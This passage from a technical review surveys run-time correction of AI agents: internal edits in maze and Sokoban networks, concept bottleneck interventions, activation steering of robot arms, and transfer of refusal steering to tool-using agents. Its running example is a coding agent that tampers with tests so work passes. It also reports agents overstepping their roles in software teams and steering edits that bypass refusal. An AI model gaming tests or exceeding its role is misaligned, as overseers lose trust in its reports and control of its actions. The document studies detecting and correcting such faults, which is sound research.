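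Editing the path channels worked better than editing along the probes. An edit again counted as successful if it caused any one of the alternative moves. Edits to the box channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits along the box probe. For the agent's own movement, the success rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. Edits to the channels that hold the next action succeeded up to 99.7% of the time, but these edits amount to choosing the agent's move for it.

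Like the maze network, this network has redundant channels, with three to six for each direction in which a box can move. Some hold moves for roughly the next ten steps and others hold later ones, so a plan can include two different pushes from the same square at different times. Having copies in several layers also lets a plan spread across the board faster. Four other networks trained from different random starting points had a similar organisation.

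The agent normally prefers short routes, but this preference seems to have no variable that an engineer could edit. The path channels do not represent a route's length. The preference comes from timing, because a plan grows a few squares at a time and the shorter one usually connects first. When the researchers started the network with two partly built routes, each two squares from completion, it chose the 13-square route over the 7-square one. A fault that arises this way might be impossible to correct by changing a single stored value.

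Understanding the mechanism helped with a different fault. The agent had trained on 10 × 10 boards and failed on some larger ones because the plan's activations faded as the route grew longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain and update the memory by 1.2 fixed this in several cases. In one family of zig-zag levels, the largest board the agent could solve grew from 15 × 15 to 25 × 25. With a factor of 1.4, the plan for a 40 × 40 level got stuck in a loop. This method changes the weights rather than the agent's internal state, but unlike the edits to individual squares, it corrected a class of failures without anyone solving the levels first.

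### Knowing the right answer in advance

For the Sokoban plan edits, a person who could see the whole board chose the squares and directions, which is harder to do in a less predictable world. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied a version of Bush and colleagues' method to three driving models. They used probes to read where each model expected another vehicle to be one to four seconds later, and where it planned to drive its own car. They changed the prediction about the other vehicle at an early layer and checked whether the plan for the car changed at a later one.

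The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for a model that imitates recorded drivers, 37 of 58 for one trained by reinforcement learning, and 40 of 64 for a model that predicts the paths of several vehicles. In most of these cases, the researchers had deliberately made the other vehicle appear to be on a collision course. They corrected a mistaken prediction in only 34 cases across the three models. These corrections often improved the plan, but the researchers measured the plan that the probe decoded, not how the car then drove.

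To correct a prediction, the researchers used the other vehicle's true future position, which is available in a recording but not on the road. The models' activations would not have given much warning either. Before simulated collisions, the imitation model's signal for the nearby vehicle became clearly concentrated around the car only in the last ten steps, or about one second. An automatic edit triggered by this change would probably come too late.

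Scale may be a further obstacle. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a similar task to GPT-OSS-20B, a language model thousands of times larger than the maze network. The model read a grid as text and chose moves towards a goal. Probes could recover a rough map from its activations, including the goal's approximate position. The researchers then replaced some of these activations with ones from a run in which the goal or the agent was elsewhere and a different move was correct.

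Replacing the activations for the tokens that describe the grid at one layer at a time did not change the model's move in any of 456 runs. Replacing them at all layers at once always changed the move, but this has nearly the same effect as giving the model a different grid to read. These results suggest that the information is spread across layers, and that an edit like the one to channel 55 would not redirect this agent. However, the experiment tested only three layers individually, and only on small grids, so a better choice of layer might have worked.

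## Agents built with named concepts that a person can overwrite

In the maze, Sokoban and driving experiments, researchers looked for goals and plans inside trained networks and often found only some of the copies. Developers can instead decide before training where the information will be. A concept bottleneck policy learns to predict a list of named concepts, such as "the door is open", and to choose its action from those predictions. An operator can then correct a wrong prediction with a concept intervention, without first searching for the variable.

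### Architecture and training

The network has two parts. The concept predictor $g$ turns an observation $s$ into concept values, and the action selector $f$ turns those values into an action:

$$\pi(s) = f(g(s)).$$

Training on reward alone would leave the values in the middle free to represent anything, so developers add a term for concept accuracy to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda L_C, \qquad L_C = \sum_i \ell(c_i, \hat{c}_i).$$

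$L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement learning loss, and $\ell$ measures the gap between the predicted concept $\hat{c}_i$ and its correct label $c_i$. $\ell$ is the squared error for numbers, such as a distance, and a classification loss for categories.

Agents can earn less reward if the weight $\lambda$ on the concept term is too high. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) trained teams of agents this way in several games. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or below, the teams earned about as much reward as agents without concepts. Their reward dropped when $\lambda$ was above 0.75, and at 5 or more it fell to zero in all but the simplest game, because the concept term dominated the training signal.

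To correct the agent, an operator replaces $\hat{c}_i$ with the right value before $f$ runs. Suppose $g$ gives "the door is open" a value of 0.1 although the door is open. The operator writes 1, and $f$ chooses an action for an open door. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) shows two cases in a grid game where changing only this concept corrected the agent's next action.

### A robot game of tag

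Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested concept interventions on robots playing tag. One team attacks a goal and the other defends it. A robot can remove an opponent from play by tagging it, if it is close enough and facing the right way. Only the defenders learned. The attackers followed scripts in which they swept left, swept right or moved at random. The defenders had five concepts:

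- Range: whether an opponent is close enough to tag
- Strategy: whether the attackers are going left, going right or moving at random
- Target: which opponent to pursue
- Orientation: the angle to each opponent
- Position: the distance to each opponent

The "hard" variant of the policy uses all five concepts, and its action selector receives nothing else. The "soft" variant uses only Range, Strategy and Target, but it also has a residual path, which passes unlabelled numbers to the action selector alongside the concepts. With two robots on each team, the soft action selector receives 9 concept numbers and 23 residual numbers, and an operator can overwrite only the concept numbers.

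To measure the effect of interventions, a program checked the concepts at every step and replaced any wrong values. The table gives the share of games the defenders won.

| Game | Hard | Hard, corrected | Soft | Soft, corrected | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 against 2 | 83% | 84% | 51% | 55% | 19% |
| Simulation, 3 against 3 | 74% | 80% | 55% | 57% | 16% |
| Simulation, 5 against 5 | 78% | 86% | 32% | 40% | 31% |
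| Real robots, 2 against 2 | 25% | 95% | 10% | 0% | 35% |

The only statistically significant improvement was for the hard variant on real robots, which rose from 5 wins in 20 games to 19. The policies had trained only in simulation, and the real robots moved differently. The hard variant's mean squared error for Orientation rose from 0.10 in simulation to 3.48 on the robots. The action selector still worked when it received the right values, so concept interventions could correct this fault.

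However, when a program corrects every concept in the hard variant, the concept predictor no longer influences the action. The 95% therefore measures how well the action selector plays with perfect information, not how much a person would gain by fixing an occasional mistake.

The soft variant went from two wins to none, which could easily be chance. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest that its residual path carried information that was distorted by the move to real robots and that nobody could correct. But the soft variant also lacked Orientation and Position, which alone might explain the result. When the researchers corrected only Range, Strategy and Target in the hard variant, which has no residual path, it won just 20% of its real games.

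Correcting only Orientation and Position brought the win rate on the hard variant to 80%. Correcting Range and Target as well lowered it to 60%. Each rate comes from 20 games, so the difference is four wins and may be noise, but the researchers found that the extra corrections had made the predictions of Strategy worse. This can happen because each corrected action changes what the agent observes next.

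### A Pong player that watched the wrong paddle

Named concepts can also help people find a fault. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents for Atari games. These agents start from a list of objects and their properties, compute relations such as distance and speed, and use the results to choose an action. After training, the researchers converted the action selector into a decision tree so a person could follow the steps leading to each move.

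In Pong, the tree chose moves from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are correlated above 0.99. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, the agent did about as badly as a random player. Ordinary deep networks trained on Pong failed in the same way. Maps of which parts of the picture influenced those networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so they did not reveal the problem.

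The researchers fixed the fault by training a new agent with the opponent removed from the objects it could use. It scored 17.5 in normal Pong, compared with 17.2 for the agent that could use the opponent's position, and it could also play when the opponent was invisible. In a separate experiment, an agent given extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball also learned to play without relying on the opponent. In the game Kangaroo, agents had learned to punch monkeys for points instead of climbing to rescue a young kangaroo. Extra reward for moving towards the young kangaroo led agents to complete the level. All three corrections required training, and none was a run-time edit.

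A normal concept intervention could not have corrected the Pong player, because its concepts were already accurate. The agent used the opponent's position for the wrong purpose. An operator would have had to write in a false value, such as the height of the ball in place of the height of the opponent's paddle. This might work, since the agent moves according to that number, but Delfosse and colleagues did not try it. Similarly, if the coding agent that rewrites tests correctly represents that a test is right and changes it anyway, there is no mistaken concept for an operator to fix.

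### Information that leaks around the concepts

Even when a concept is wrong, overwriting it may not have the intended effect. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes how a concept's value can carry information beyond what its name covers, either about other concepts or about the task. The second kind, task leakage, occurs when

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),$$

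where $Y$ is the correct output and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In the game of tag, for example, a network might give Range a value of 0.95 for a slow opponent and 0.90 for a fast one. Both mean "in range", but the action selector could use the difference to work out the opponent's speed.

Overwriting Range with 1 erases the information about speed from that value. If the network also encodes speed in the value for Target, that information remains until somebody overwrites Target too. Overwriting these values does not remove information carried by a residual path.

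Grupen tested for leakage by replacing all of his agents' concept values with the true ones at every step of a game called Clean Up. If the agents had relied heavily on extra information hidden in those values, their reward should have dropped sharply. It fell only slightly, which suggests some leakage but not much. His agents had no residual path, though, so the result may not apply to agents that have one.

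In an agent with a residual path, correcting a wrong concept can turn a correct action into a wrong one. Suppose a robot should go left when its opponent is on the left. The concept wrongly places the opponent on the right, but the residual path carries a signal that reverses the concept's effect, so the robot goes left anyway. If an operator corrects the concept to "left", the signal still reverses its effect and the robot goes right.

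Zabounidis and colleagues tried to keep concept information out of the residual path by removing correlations between the path and the concepts. This would not remove the signal in the example if left and right are equally common and the concept is wrong equally often in both cases, because the signal would then be uncorrelated with the concept's value. The example is extreme, since a network that could compute such a signal could usually have predicted the concept correctly.

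Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that the problem is general. Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed that leakage is harmless if the residual path holds all the relevant information that the concepts lack, and each concept's information stays in its own value. Verghese and colleagues construct cases that meet the second condition exactly and the first as closely as one likes, but in which correcting the concepts still increases the error by an arbitrarily large amount.

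In these experiments, the harm caused by correcting every concept is also measured separately from the harm caused by correcting only some, which is what a busy operator would do. Training a model to perform well with every concept corrected reduced the harm from full correction but did not reliably prevent harm from partial correction. Harm from partial correction became rarer and smaller, with no loss of accuracy, when training also penalized the model each time one more correction increased its error. The models made only a single prediction, so the results don't show whether the penalty would also work for an agent whose corrections affect its later observations.

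### Task performance and control

Removing the residual path would prevent the worst of these problems, but it can make the agent much less capable. In the two-against-two simulation, a hard variant with only Range, Strategy and Target won 23% of its games, while the soft variant with the same three concepts won 51%. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept lists are usually incomplete, so some leakage is often necessary for good performance. Training the two parts of the network separately and passing only definite yes-or-no concepts between them also reduces leakage. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), this lowers performance too, because the two parts cannot adapt to each other.

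A better list of concepts would ease the trade-off. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, choose concepts automatically from a larger set. Their method compares pairs of states by the future reward each action would bring, and picks concepts that separate the states where these rewards differ. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest such difference left between two states with identical concept values, the best policy using those concepts loses at most

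$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

in expected total reward, where $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, this is $20{,}000\,\varepsilon$, so the guarantee is weak for long tasks.

In experiments, Raman and colleagues deliberately undertrained their agents and then corrected a random half of the concepts. Agents with concepts chosen by the new method earned 87% more reward than the best alternative in a grid game and 40% more in a pole-balancing task, but only 4% more in Pong and 0.5% more in a boxing game.

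*Prism* (2026) describes a Go-playing agent that did about as well with a bottleneck as without one. Overwriting its current concept with another changed its move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. However, its concepts have numbers instead of names that people understand, so an operator who wanted a particular change would not know which concept to choose.

### Who supplies the right values

People first have to label concepts for training. When Ye and colleagues ran the joint training method from the tag study on five games, it used between 1 million and 15 million labelled states. Their own method, LICORICE, reached nearly the same reward with 300 to 5,000. It alternates between learning concepts and learning behaviour, so that the labels cover situations the improving agent encounters. It also skips near-identical states and selects states for labelling where several concept predictors disagree.

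When the language model GPT-4o supplied the labels, agents trained on them reached 83% and 88% of the maximum reward in two grid games, but less than 25% in the other three games, which required precise positions or speeds. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

Once the agent is running, somebody also has to notice wrong values and know the right ones. In the tag study and in the tests by Grupen and by Ye and colleagues, software supplied the corrections. A human operator would have to supply them continually. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, trained a robot model that predicted concepts, such as whether a mug was in the microwave, with an average accuracy of 91.9%. If an agent used ten concepts with this accuracy and their errors were independent, the operator would have to correct at least one concept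 at about 57% of steps.

How often a person can intervene depends on the task. Raman and colleagues include a simulation of insulin dosing with one decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, which leaves time to check a value. There is almost no time to do so when a robot is chasing an opponent. If software can supply the right values fast enough, the operator could connect it permanently to the action selector and remove the concept predictor.

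Some concepts stay the same for a whole episode, so a person could set them once. The attackers' strategy in tag is one example. For the coding agent, another could be whether a test's expected answer is correct. But on the real robots, correcting the angles and distances to opponents helped most, and those change at every step.

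## Choosing when an edit applies and how strong it is

In the game of tag, a program supplied new corrections at every step. Most internal edits are cruder, because an engineer picks a direction and a strength that stay the same whatever the agent is doing. A strength that corrects the fault at one moment may be too weak or much too strong at another. An edit that is always on can also spoil decisions that needed no correction.

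### Fixed edits on robot arms

Robots are convenient for studying this, because a program can measure the arm's height and speed at every step. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, edited two vision-language-action models. Their edits act on the feed-forward layer, the small per-token network in each transformer block. Its output is a weighted sum over its neurons:

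$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\,w_i.$$

Each neuron $i$ has a fixed vector $w_i$ and an activation $a_i(x)$ that depends on the input. To find out what a neuron contributes, the researchers converted $w_i$ into scores for every token in the vocabulary, as the model does with its final vector. A neuron whose highest-scoring tokens are words like "slow" is a candidate for slowing the arm. They chose a group of such neurons and set all their activations to the same constant $\alpha$ at every step. This latent override needs no labelled examples or further training.

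In simulation, editing groups chosen for "fast" made OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, move its arm 27.7% further on average than editing groups chosen for "slow". This figure compares the two edits with each other, so either one could still leave the arm close to its normal behaviour.

The researchers then edited a smaller model, $\pi_0$-FAST, on a real arm, with 10 runs for each condition. The edit for "low" produced the lowest paths, and the edit for "slow" produced the smallest movements. Editing random neurons had little effect, and adding the word to the prompt had a weaker effect than the edit. The edits for "high" and "fast" produced movements much like those of the unedited model, perhaps because the model already treats its normal movement as high and fast. Mini and colleagues had the same problem with the maze network, where each vector worked in only one direction.

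In the speed test, the robot carried out only the unedited actions, while software recorded what each edited version would have done from the same position. The test therefore measured how much the edits slowed the proposed actions, but not whether a slowed robot would still finish its task.

An edit can also carry outdated information. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded a model's activations during one task and wrote them over its activations during another. In simulation, the model $\pi_{0.5}$ followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. In tests on a real arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position during recording. In all 50 runs with the edit, the arm went to the old position and either grasped whatever block was there or closed on empty air. The unedited policy went to the object's new position. A steering vector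 carries much less information than a full set of recorded activations, so the problem should be milder, but any details specific to the examples used to build the vector can also become outdated.

### Adjusting the strength at every step

Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, keep Häon and colleagues' way of choosing neurons but change the constant at each step. Their method, CTRL-STEER, uses 10 neurons linked to words such as "up" and "forward". A program measures the quantity to be controlled, $c_t$, and subtracts it from a target $c^*$ to get the error:

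$$e_t = c^* - c_t.$$

For height, the target is twice the arm's starting height. For speed, it is 30 cm/s. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard tool in engineering, turns the error into a strength:

$$\alpha_t = K_P\,e_t + K_I\,S_t + K_D\,d_t.$$

Here $S_t$ is the sum of all errors so far, $d_t$ is the change in the error since the previous step, and the gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the weight of each term. The first term responds to the current error. The sum grows while the arm stays short of the target, so a persistent gap leads to a stronger edit. The last term weakens the edit when the error is shrinking fast, which limits overshoot. Babu and colleagues set the three gains to 4.0, 0.5 and 1.0. They kept $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 20 because stronger edits had made the robot fail. If the arm is 0.5 m below its target, was 0.6 m below it one step earlier, and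 its errors so far add up to 4 m, the strength is $2 + 2 - 0.1 = 3.9$.

A PID controller only reacts to errors and has no notion of whether the robot will finish its task. Babu and colleagues therefore also trained a controller by reinforcement learning. It sets a separate strength for each neuron, and its reward combines the quantity to be raised with success at the task:

$$r_t = r_{\text{steer}}(t) + \lambda\, r_{\text{task}}.$$

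The values of $\lambda$ tested for height ranged from 100 to 1,000. At run time, this learned controller receives the neurons' activations, the latest change in those activations, its own previous output and the time elapsed. It does not receive the measured height or speed, which affect it only through the reward in training.

The main test used OpenVLA on four suites of LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. Each figure below is the share of 800 runs in which the robot completed its task.

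| Edit | Success when raising height | Success when raising speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Fixed, strength 5 | 70.8% | 71.6% |
| Fixed, strength 10 | 71.3% | 57.9% |
| Fixed, strength 20 | 27.4% | 1.9% |
| PID controller | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| Learned controller | 73.9% | 76.1% |

Feedback control looks much better than a fixed edit of 20, the strongest fixed edit tested. However, a fixed edit of 5 kept success near 71% for both height and speed, as did an edit of 10 for height. The learned controller's 2.5-point lead over the unedited robot on height could easily be chance. Its 4.8-point lead on speed is about two standard errors if the runs are independent.

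### Whether the arm moved higher or faster

These task success figures mean little unless the arm also moved as intended, because an edit of zero would preserve task success. On the LIBERO suites, it mostly did not. With the PID controller, the robot's average height was within half a centimetre of the unedited robot's on every suite. The learned controller raised the average by at most 0.6 cm and lowered it by 2.8 cm on the suite of long tasks. It changed the average speed by at most about 0.2 cm/s on any suite, although the target was 30 cm/s and the unedited averages were between 11 and 18 cm/s.

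Babu and colleagues point out that averages include time spent grasping objects near the table. They also report how far the speed exceeded 20 cm/s during fast movement. The learned controller lowered this figure on the long-task and goal suites, where it also improved task success most. It may have learned to help the robot complete tasks without making it faster.

The preferred measure of height is the "area above threshold", which adds up the arm's height above a set level over the whole run. It rises when the arm goes higher, but also when the run lasts longer. On the suite of spatial tasks, an edit with a fixed strength of 10 beat both controllers on area and success, with an area of 110.9 and a success rate of 84%, compared with 98.0 and 79.5% for the learned controller. The area varied so much between runs that the difference in area means little, but the fixed edit was at least competitive.

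The paper illustrates its method with a task in which the robot must put a mug into a microwave. A strong fixed edit makes the robot lift the mug into the top of the microwave, whereas the learned controller weakens the edit in time to avoid this. Feedback could plausibly help in this way, but in the 20 height-steering runs of that task, the success rate was 50% with no edit, with the best fixed edit and with either controller.

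Results on a second model, X-VLA, are more favourable. The learned controller raised the area above threshold from 161.6 to 400.3, while success barely changed (60% compared with 59%). Average height fell slightly, from 1.041 m to 1.037 m, so the arm probably spent longer in the air without going higher.

The best evidence for CTRL-STEER comes from OpenVLA on pick-and-place tasks from BridgeData V2, where the learned controller raised average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s and success from 40% to 48.9%. A fixed edit of 20 reached 25.2 cm/s, but success fell to 14.9%. The PID controller reached 18.9 cm/s with 45.8% success.

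The experiments show that weakening an edit can protect task success. On BridgeData V2, the weaker edits still produced some of the intended change. On LIBERO, the controllers maintained task success partly by editing less.

The learned controller also needs a reward and a separate training run for each task. Babu and colleagues start that training from the PID controller's outputs. Without this starting point, average success when raising speed was 71.0%, no better than with no edit. An operator who has a reward and a simulator could retrain the policy instead, so this method is closer to reward-based correction than "steering" suggests. Unlike retraining, it leaves the policy's weights unchanged, so the correction is easy to switch off. The PID controller needs a sensor, a target and three gains, but no training.

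### Editing only outside a target range

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, adjust the strength without waiting for an error in the robot's movement. They train a linear probe to predict a property of the robot's behaviour from the activations at one layer, averaged over tokens. At each step, they compare the probe's reading $\hat{\xi} = w \cdot x + b$ with a target range from $\xi_{\min}$ to $\xi_{\max}$, and add

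$$u = \begin{cases} (\xi_{\max} - \hat{\xi})\, w / \lVert w \rVert^2 & \text{if } \hat{\xi} > \xi_{\max} \\ (\xi_{\min} - \hat{\xi})\, w / \lVert w \rVert^2 & \text{if } \hat{\xi} < \xi_{\min} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

to every token's vector. This is the smallest change that brings the reading to the edge of the range. With a range of 2 to 4, readings of 1, 3 and 5 would receive shifts of $+1$, $0$ and $-1$. A fixed shift of $+1$ would turn them into 2, 4 and 6, and leave the last one further outside than before.

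The researchers tested the method on $\pi_{0.5}$ and compared it with prompts and with the fixed neuron edits from Häon and colleagues. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot made the preferred choice. They ran each method 100 times on the wine bottle task, which was in simulation, and 50 times on each task with the real robot.

| Preferred choice | No edit | Prompt | Fixed neuron edit | Range edit |
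|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Hold a full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

These are large improvements, and the edit made the model only about 1% slower. However, the fixed neuron edits use different directions as well as a constant strength, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of varying the strength. The researchers also trained the probes on the 50 unedited runs of the same task, so it is unclear how well a probe would work on a new task.

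The formula guarantees that the probe's reading ends up inside the range, but not that the robot behaves accordingly. In 26% of the edited runs, the robot still took the mug by its rim and put a finger of the gripper into the coffee. These runs violate the second premise, that changing the representation changes the behaviour as intended.

For some faults, a simpler correction outside the network works well. Buurmeijer and colleagues also limited how high the arm lifted an object. The range edit greatly increased the share of runs within the limit, but so did clipping, in which software overrides the commanded movement. An internal edit is more useful for a choice such as which part of a mug to grasp, which can't be specified as a simple limit on the arm's movement.

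### From chat to a tool-using agent

A robot's software can measure height, but no sensor measures test tampering, so the operator of a coding agent would usually have to choose a strength from earlier tests. Researchers mostly run such tests on single chat questions. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) examined whether a strength chosen in chat has the same effect in an agent loop with tools.

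An obvious way to compare the two settings is to apply the same strength in both and divide the effects:

$$T = \frac{\Delta_{\text{agent}}}{\Delta_{\text{chat}}}.$$

A ratio below 1 seems to mean that the agent loop weakens the edit, and a ratio above 1 that the loop amplifies it. Pinto had earlier used this ratio to sort models into these two groups. But the effect of an edit is nonlinear in its strength. It usually follows an S-shaped dose-response curve, with little effect at first, then a steep rise, then a plateau.

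Suppose the share of responses that an edit changes is

$$E(\alpha) = \frac{\alpha^4}{\alpha^4 + m^4},$$

with $m = 10$ in chat and $m = 20$ in the agent loop. At a strength of 10, the edit changes 50% of chat responses and about 6% of agent responses, so $T$ is 0.12. At a strength of 40, it changes 99.6% and 94.1%, so $T$ is 0.94. Somebody who tested only the lower strength would conclude that the edit hardly works in agents. Somebody who tested only the higher one would conclude that it carries over almost perfectly. Both would have missed that the agent needs twice the dose.

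The half-effect strength $m$ is the strength at which the edit has half of its full effect. Pinto estimated $m$ separately in chat and in the agent loop by testing at least five strengths in each and fitting a curve. The edits either made a model refuse requests or stopped it from refusing. The table gives the six combinations of model and edit that passed his validity checks. The ratio in the last column is more informative than the raw difference, because a unit of strength means something different in each model.

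| Model and edit | Half-effect strength in chat | Half-effect strength in agent loop | Agent / chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce refusal | 4.8 | 5.9 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2-7B, bypass refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-12B, induce refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bypass refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 |

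For Qwen2.5-7B, the refusal edit's half-effect strength in chat is 60% higher than the agent needs for the same effect. For Llama-3.1-8B, it is about 17% too low. For Qwen2.5-3B, the difference between chat and agent use is small and could be zero.

Pinto also calculated $T$ at different strengths for five of these combinations, all but Gemma. In all five, $T$ was below 1 at some strengths and above 1 at others. It rose from 0.07 to 1.11 for Llama and fell from 10.05 to 0.84 for Qwen2.5-7B's refusal edit. At one strength for each, these two models had almost the same $T$, 1.00 and 1.04, although their half-effect strengths had moved in opposite directions.

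The curves reached similar upper levels in chat and in the agent loop, so the edits still worked in agents but at different doses. Pinto tested several explanations for the difference. For example, activations were 9% to 14% smaller in the agent loop than in chat, which would make a fixed dose relatively stronger. That would lower the half-effect strength in every model, but in Llama the half-effect strength rose.

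That rise is the least certain result in the table. Its 95% interval excludes zero in the main analysis but includes zero under a stricter rule that drops the highest doses. No model other than Llama clearly needs a stronger edit as an agent than in chat. The evidence that agents can need a weaker edit is better, since it comes from three models.

One excluded combination shows how testing at very high strengths can distort the estimate of half-effect strength. OLMo-2-7B's refusal edit worked almost perfectly in the agent loop at a strength of 30 but had no effect at 43, where nearly all the outputs were incoherent. The fitted curve put the half-effect strength 20.4 higher in the agent loop than in chat, while reading the halfway point directly from the data put it 3.6 lower.

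The agents in this study were also simple. Their tools were dummies that returned fixed results, the models had 3 to 12 billion parameters and dated from around 2024, and refusal was the only behaviour tested. Pinto recomputed the whole context at every turn. An ordinary agent reuses its cache, so the effects of an edit could accumulate over many turns. He could not predict the shift for a new model, and his forecast for Gemma had the wrong sign. Until somebody finds a reliable predictor, an operator has to measure the dose-response curve in the agent that will receive the edit.

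### Edits that wait for a fault

An edit of the right strength can still do harm if it is on all the time. A conditional edit applies only when there is a sign that the agent is going wrong. In Makowski, Gode and colleagues' *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026), a person decides when to apply the edit. A robot follows written directions through a building, and its policy can either write out its reasoning before moving or move at once. With a wide-angle camera that the policy had not trained on, the share of decisions with reasoning fell from 12% to 3%.

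The researchers built a steering vector from the difference between decisions with and without reasoning. In simulation, steering at strengths of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 raised the share to 20%, 55%, 90% and 100%, while random vectors left it at 3% or less. On the real robot, the unedited policy ran first. If it got stuck or committed to a wrong turn, an operator switched on the edit at a strength of 3.

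Success rose from 37.2% to 74.4%, which matches 16 and 32 successes in 43 trials. The edit therefore seems to have turned 16 of the 27 failures into successes. But each of those 27 runs also got a second chance, and the researchers did not test how many would have succeeded if the operator had let the robot try again without the edit. They note that a practical system would need to trigger the edit without an operator.

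Software can trigger an edit by reading the model's activations. In earlier work on refusal, Lee and colleagues built a vector from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts and used it to decide whether to apply a refusal edit. Without such a condition, an edit that strengthens refusal can also make the model reject harmless requests. A probe can trigger edits for other faults, but it will miss some faults and raise some false alarms.

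Suppose a share $q$ of an agent's decisions are faulty. The detector catches a share $r$ of these and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the good decisions. When the edit is on, it corrects a share $s$ of faulty decisions and spoils a share $d$ of good ones. The net gain per decision is then

$$q\,r\,s - (1 - q)\,f\,d.$$

An edit that is always on has $r = f = 1$. In a hypothetical example, the coding agent makes 1,000 changes to files, and 40 of them tamper with tests. An edit that corrects 80% of the tampering and spoils 5% of the honest changes would correct 32 changes and spoil 48 if it were always on. If the edit were applied only to changes flagged by a detector that catches 75% of the tampering and wrongly flags 10% of the honest changes, it would correct 24 and spoil about 5. The detector makes the edit worthwhile, even though 16 cases of tampering go uncorrected instead of 8.

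This calculation counts every mistake equally, but an operator might accept several spoiled repairs to prevent one tampered test. The calculation also assumes that the edit works as well on the faults the detector catches as on those it misses. The balance depends heavily on $q$, because the rarer a fault is, the more good decisions there are for false alarms to spoil.

### Keeping agents to their roles

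*Mind Your Own Role* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed and conditional edits that use the same steering vectors. It studies teams of language-model agents that develop software together, each with a role such as programmer or code reviewer. Agents sometimes do another role's work. For example, a reviewer that should only comment on the code may rewrite it, which leads to duplicated work and conflicting changes.

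For each role, the researchers computed a steering vector $v$ by subtracting the model's average activations without the role's instruction from those with it. They also trained a probe on runs where the agent had kept to its role and runs where it had not. At each token, the probe gives a probability $p$ that the agent is overstepping, and this scales the edit:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, p\, v.$$

The tests compared this graded edit with a fixed edit, which leaves out $p$, and with an on/off edit, which applies at full strength whenever $p$ exceeds 0.5. They used 1,200 software tasks and two existing team systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT. Quality is an average of three scores for the finished software, on a scale from 0 to 1.

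| Edit | ChatDev with Qwen2.5-7B: tasks with overstepping | ChatDev: quality | MetaGPT with Llama-3.1-8B: tasks with overstepping | MetaGPT: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 0.755 | 25.3% | 0.685 |
| Fixed | 5.9% | 0.821 | 6.8% | 0.742 |
| On/off | 9.8% | 0.822 | 10.5% | 0.751 |
| Graded | 7.8% | 0.838 | 7.8% | 0.761 |

The fixed edit prevented the most overstepping because it did not depend on the probe. With the on/off edit, agents overstepped in about four more tasks per hundred, which is roughly the effect of the probe's missed detections. However, the fixed edit sometimes made agents that were already doing their jobs produce meaningless output. Its quality score was about 0.018 lower than the graded edit's in both systems.

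The graded edit probably does better than the on/off edit because it depends less on the exact threshold. If $p$ rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the on/off edit goes from doing nothing to full strength, while the graded edit goes from 45% to 55% of full strength. The graded edit is never completely off, but a small push seems to do little harm.

All three edits improved quality over no edit. Overstepping was common in these teams, so even the fixed edit, which was always on, was often applied when there was a fault to correct. It might do worse against a rare fault such as test tampering, which the Qwen Team found in under 4% of one model's training attempts.

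Yang and colleagues also compared the graded edit with other corrections. On ChatDev with Qwen2.5-7B, adding examples of good and bad behaviour to the prompt reduced the share of tasks with overstepping to 25.9%. Checking each response with a second model and regenerating it when necessary reduced the share to 15.3%, but the average task then took 461 seconds, compared with 341 with no correction and 211 with the graded edit. Fine-tuning on good examples reduced the share to 11.5% and gave nearly the same quality as the graded edit (0.830 compared with 0.838).

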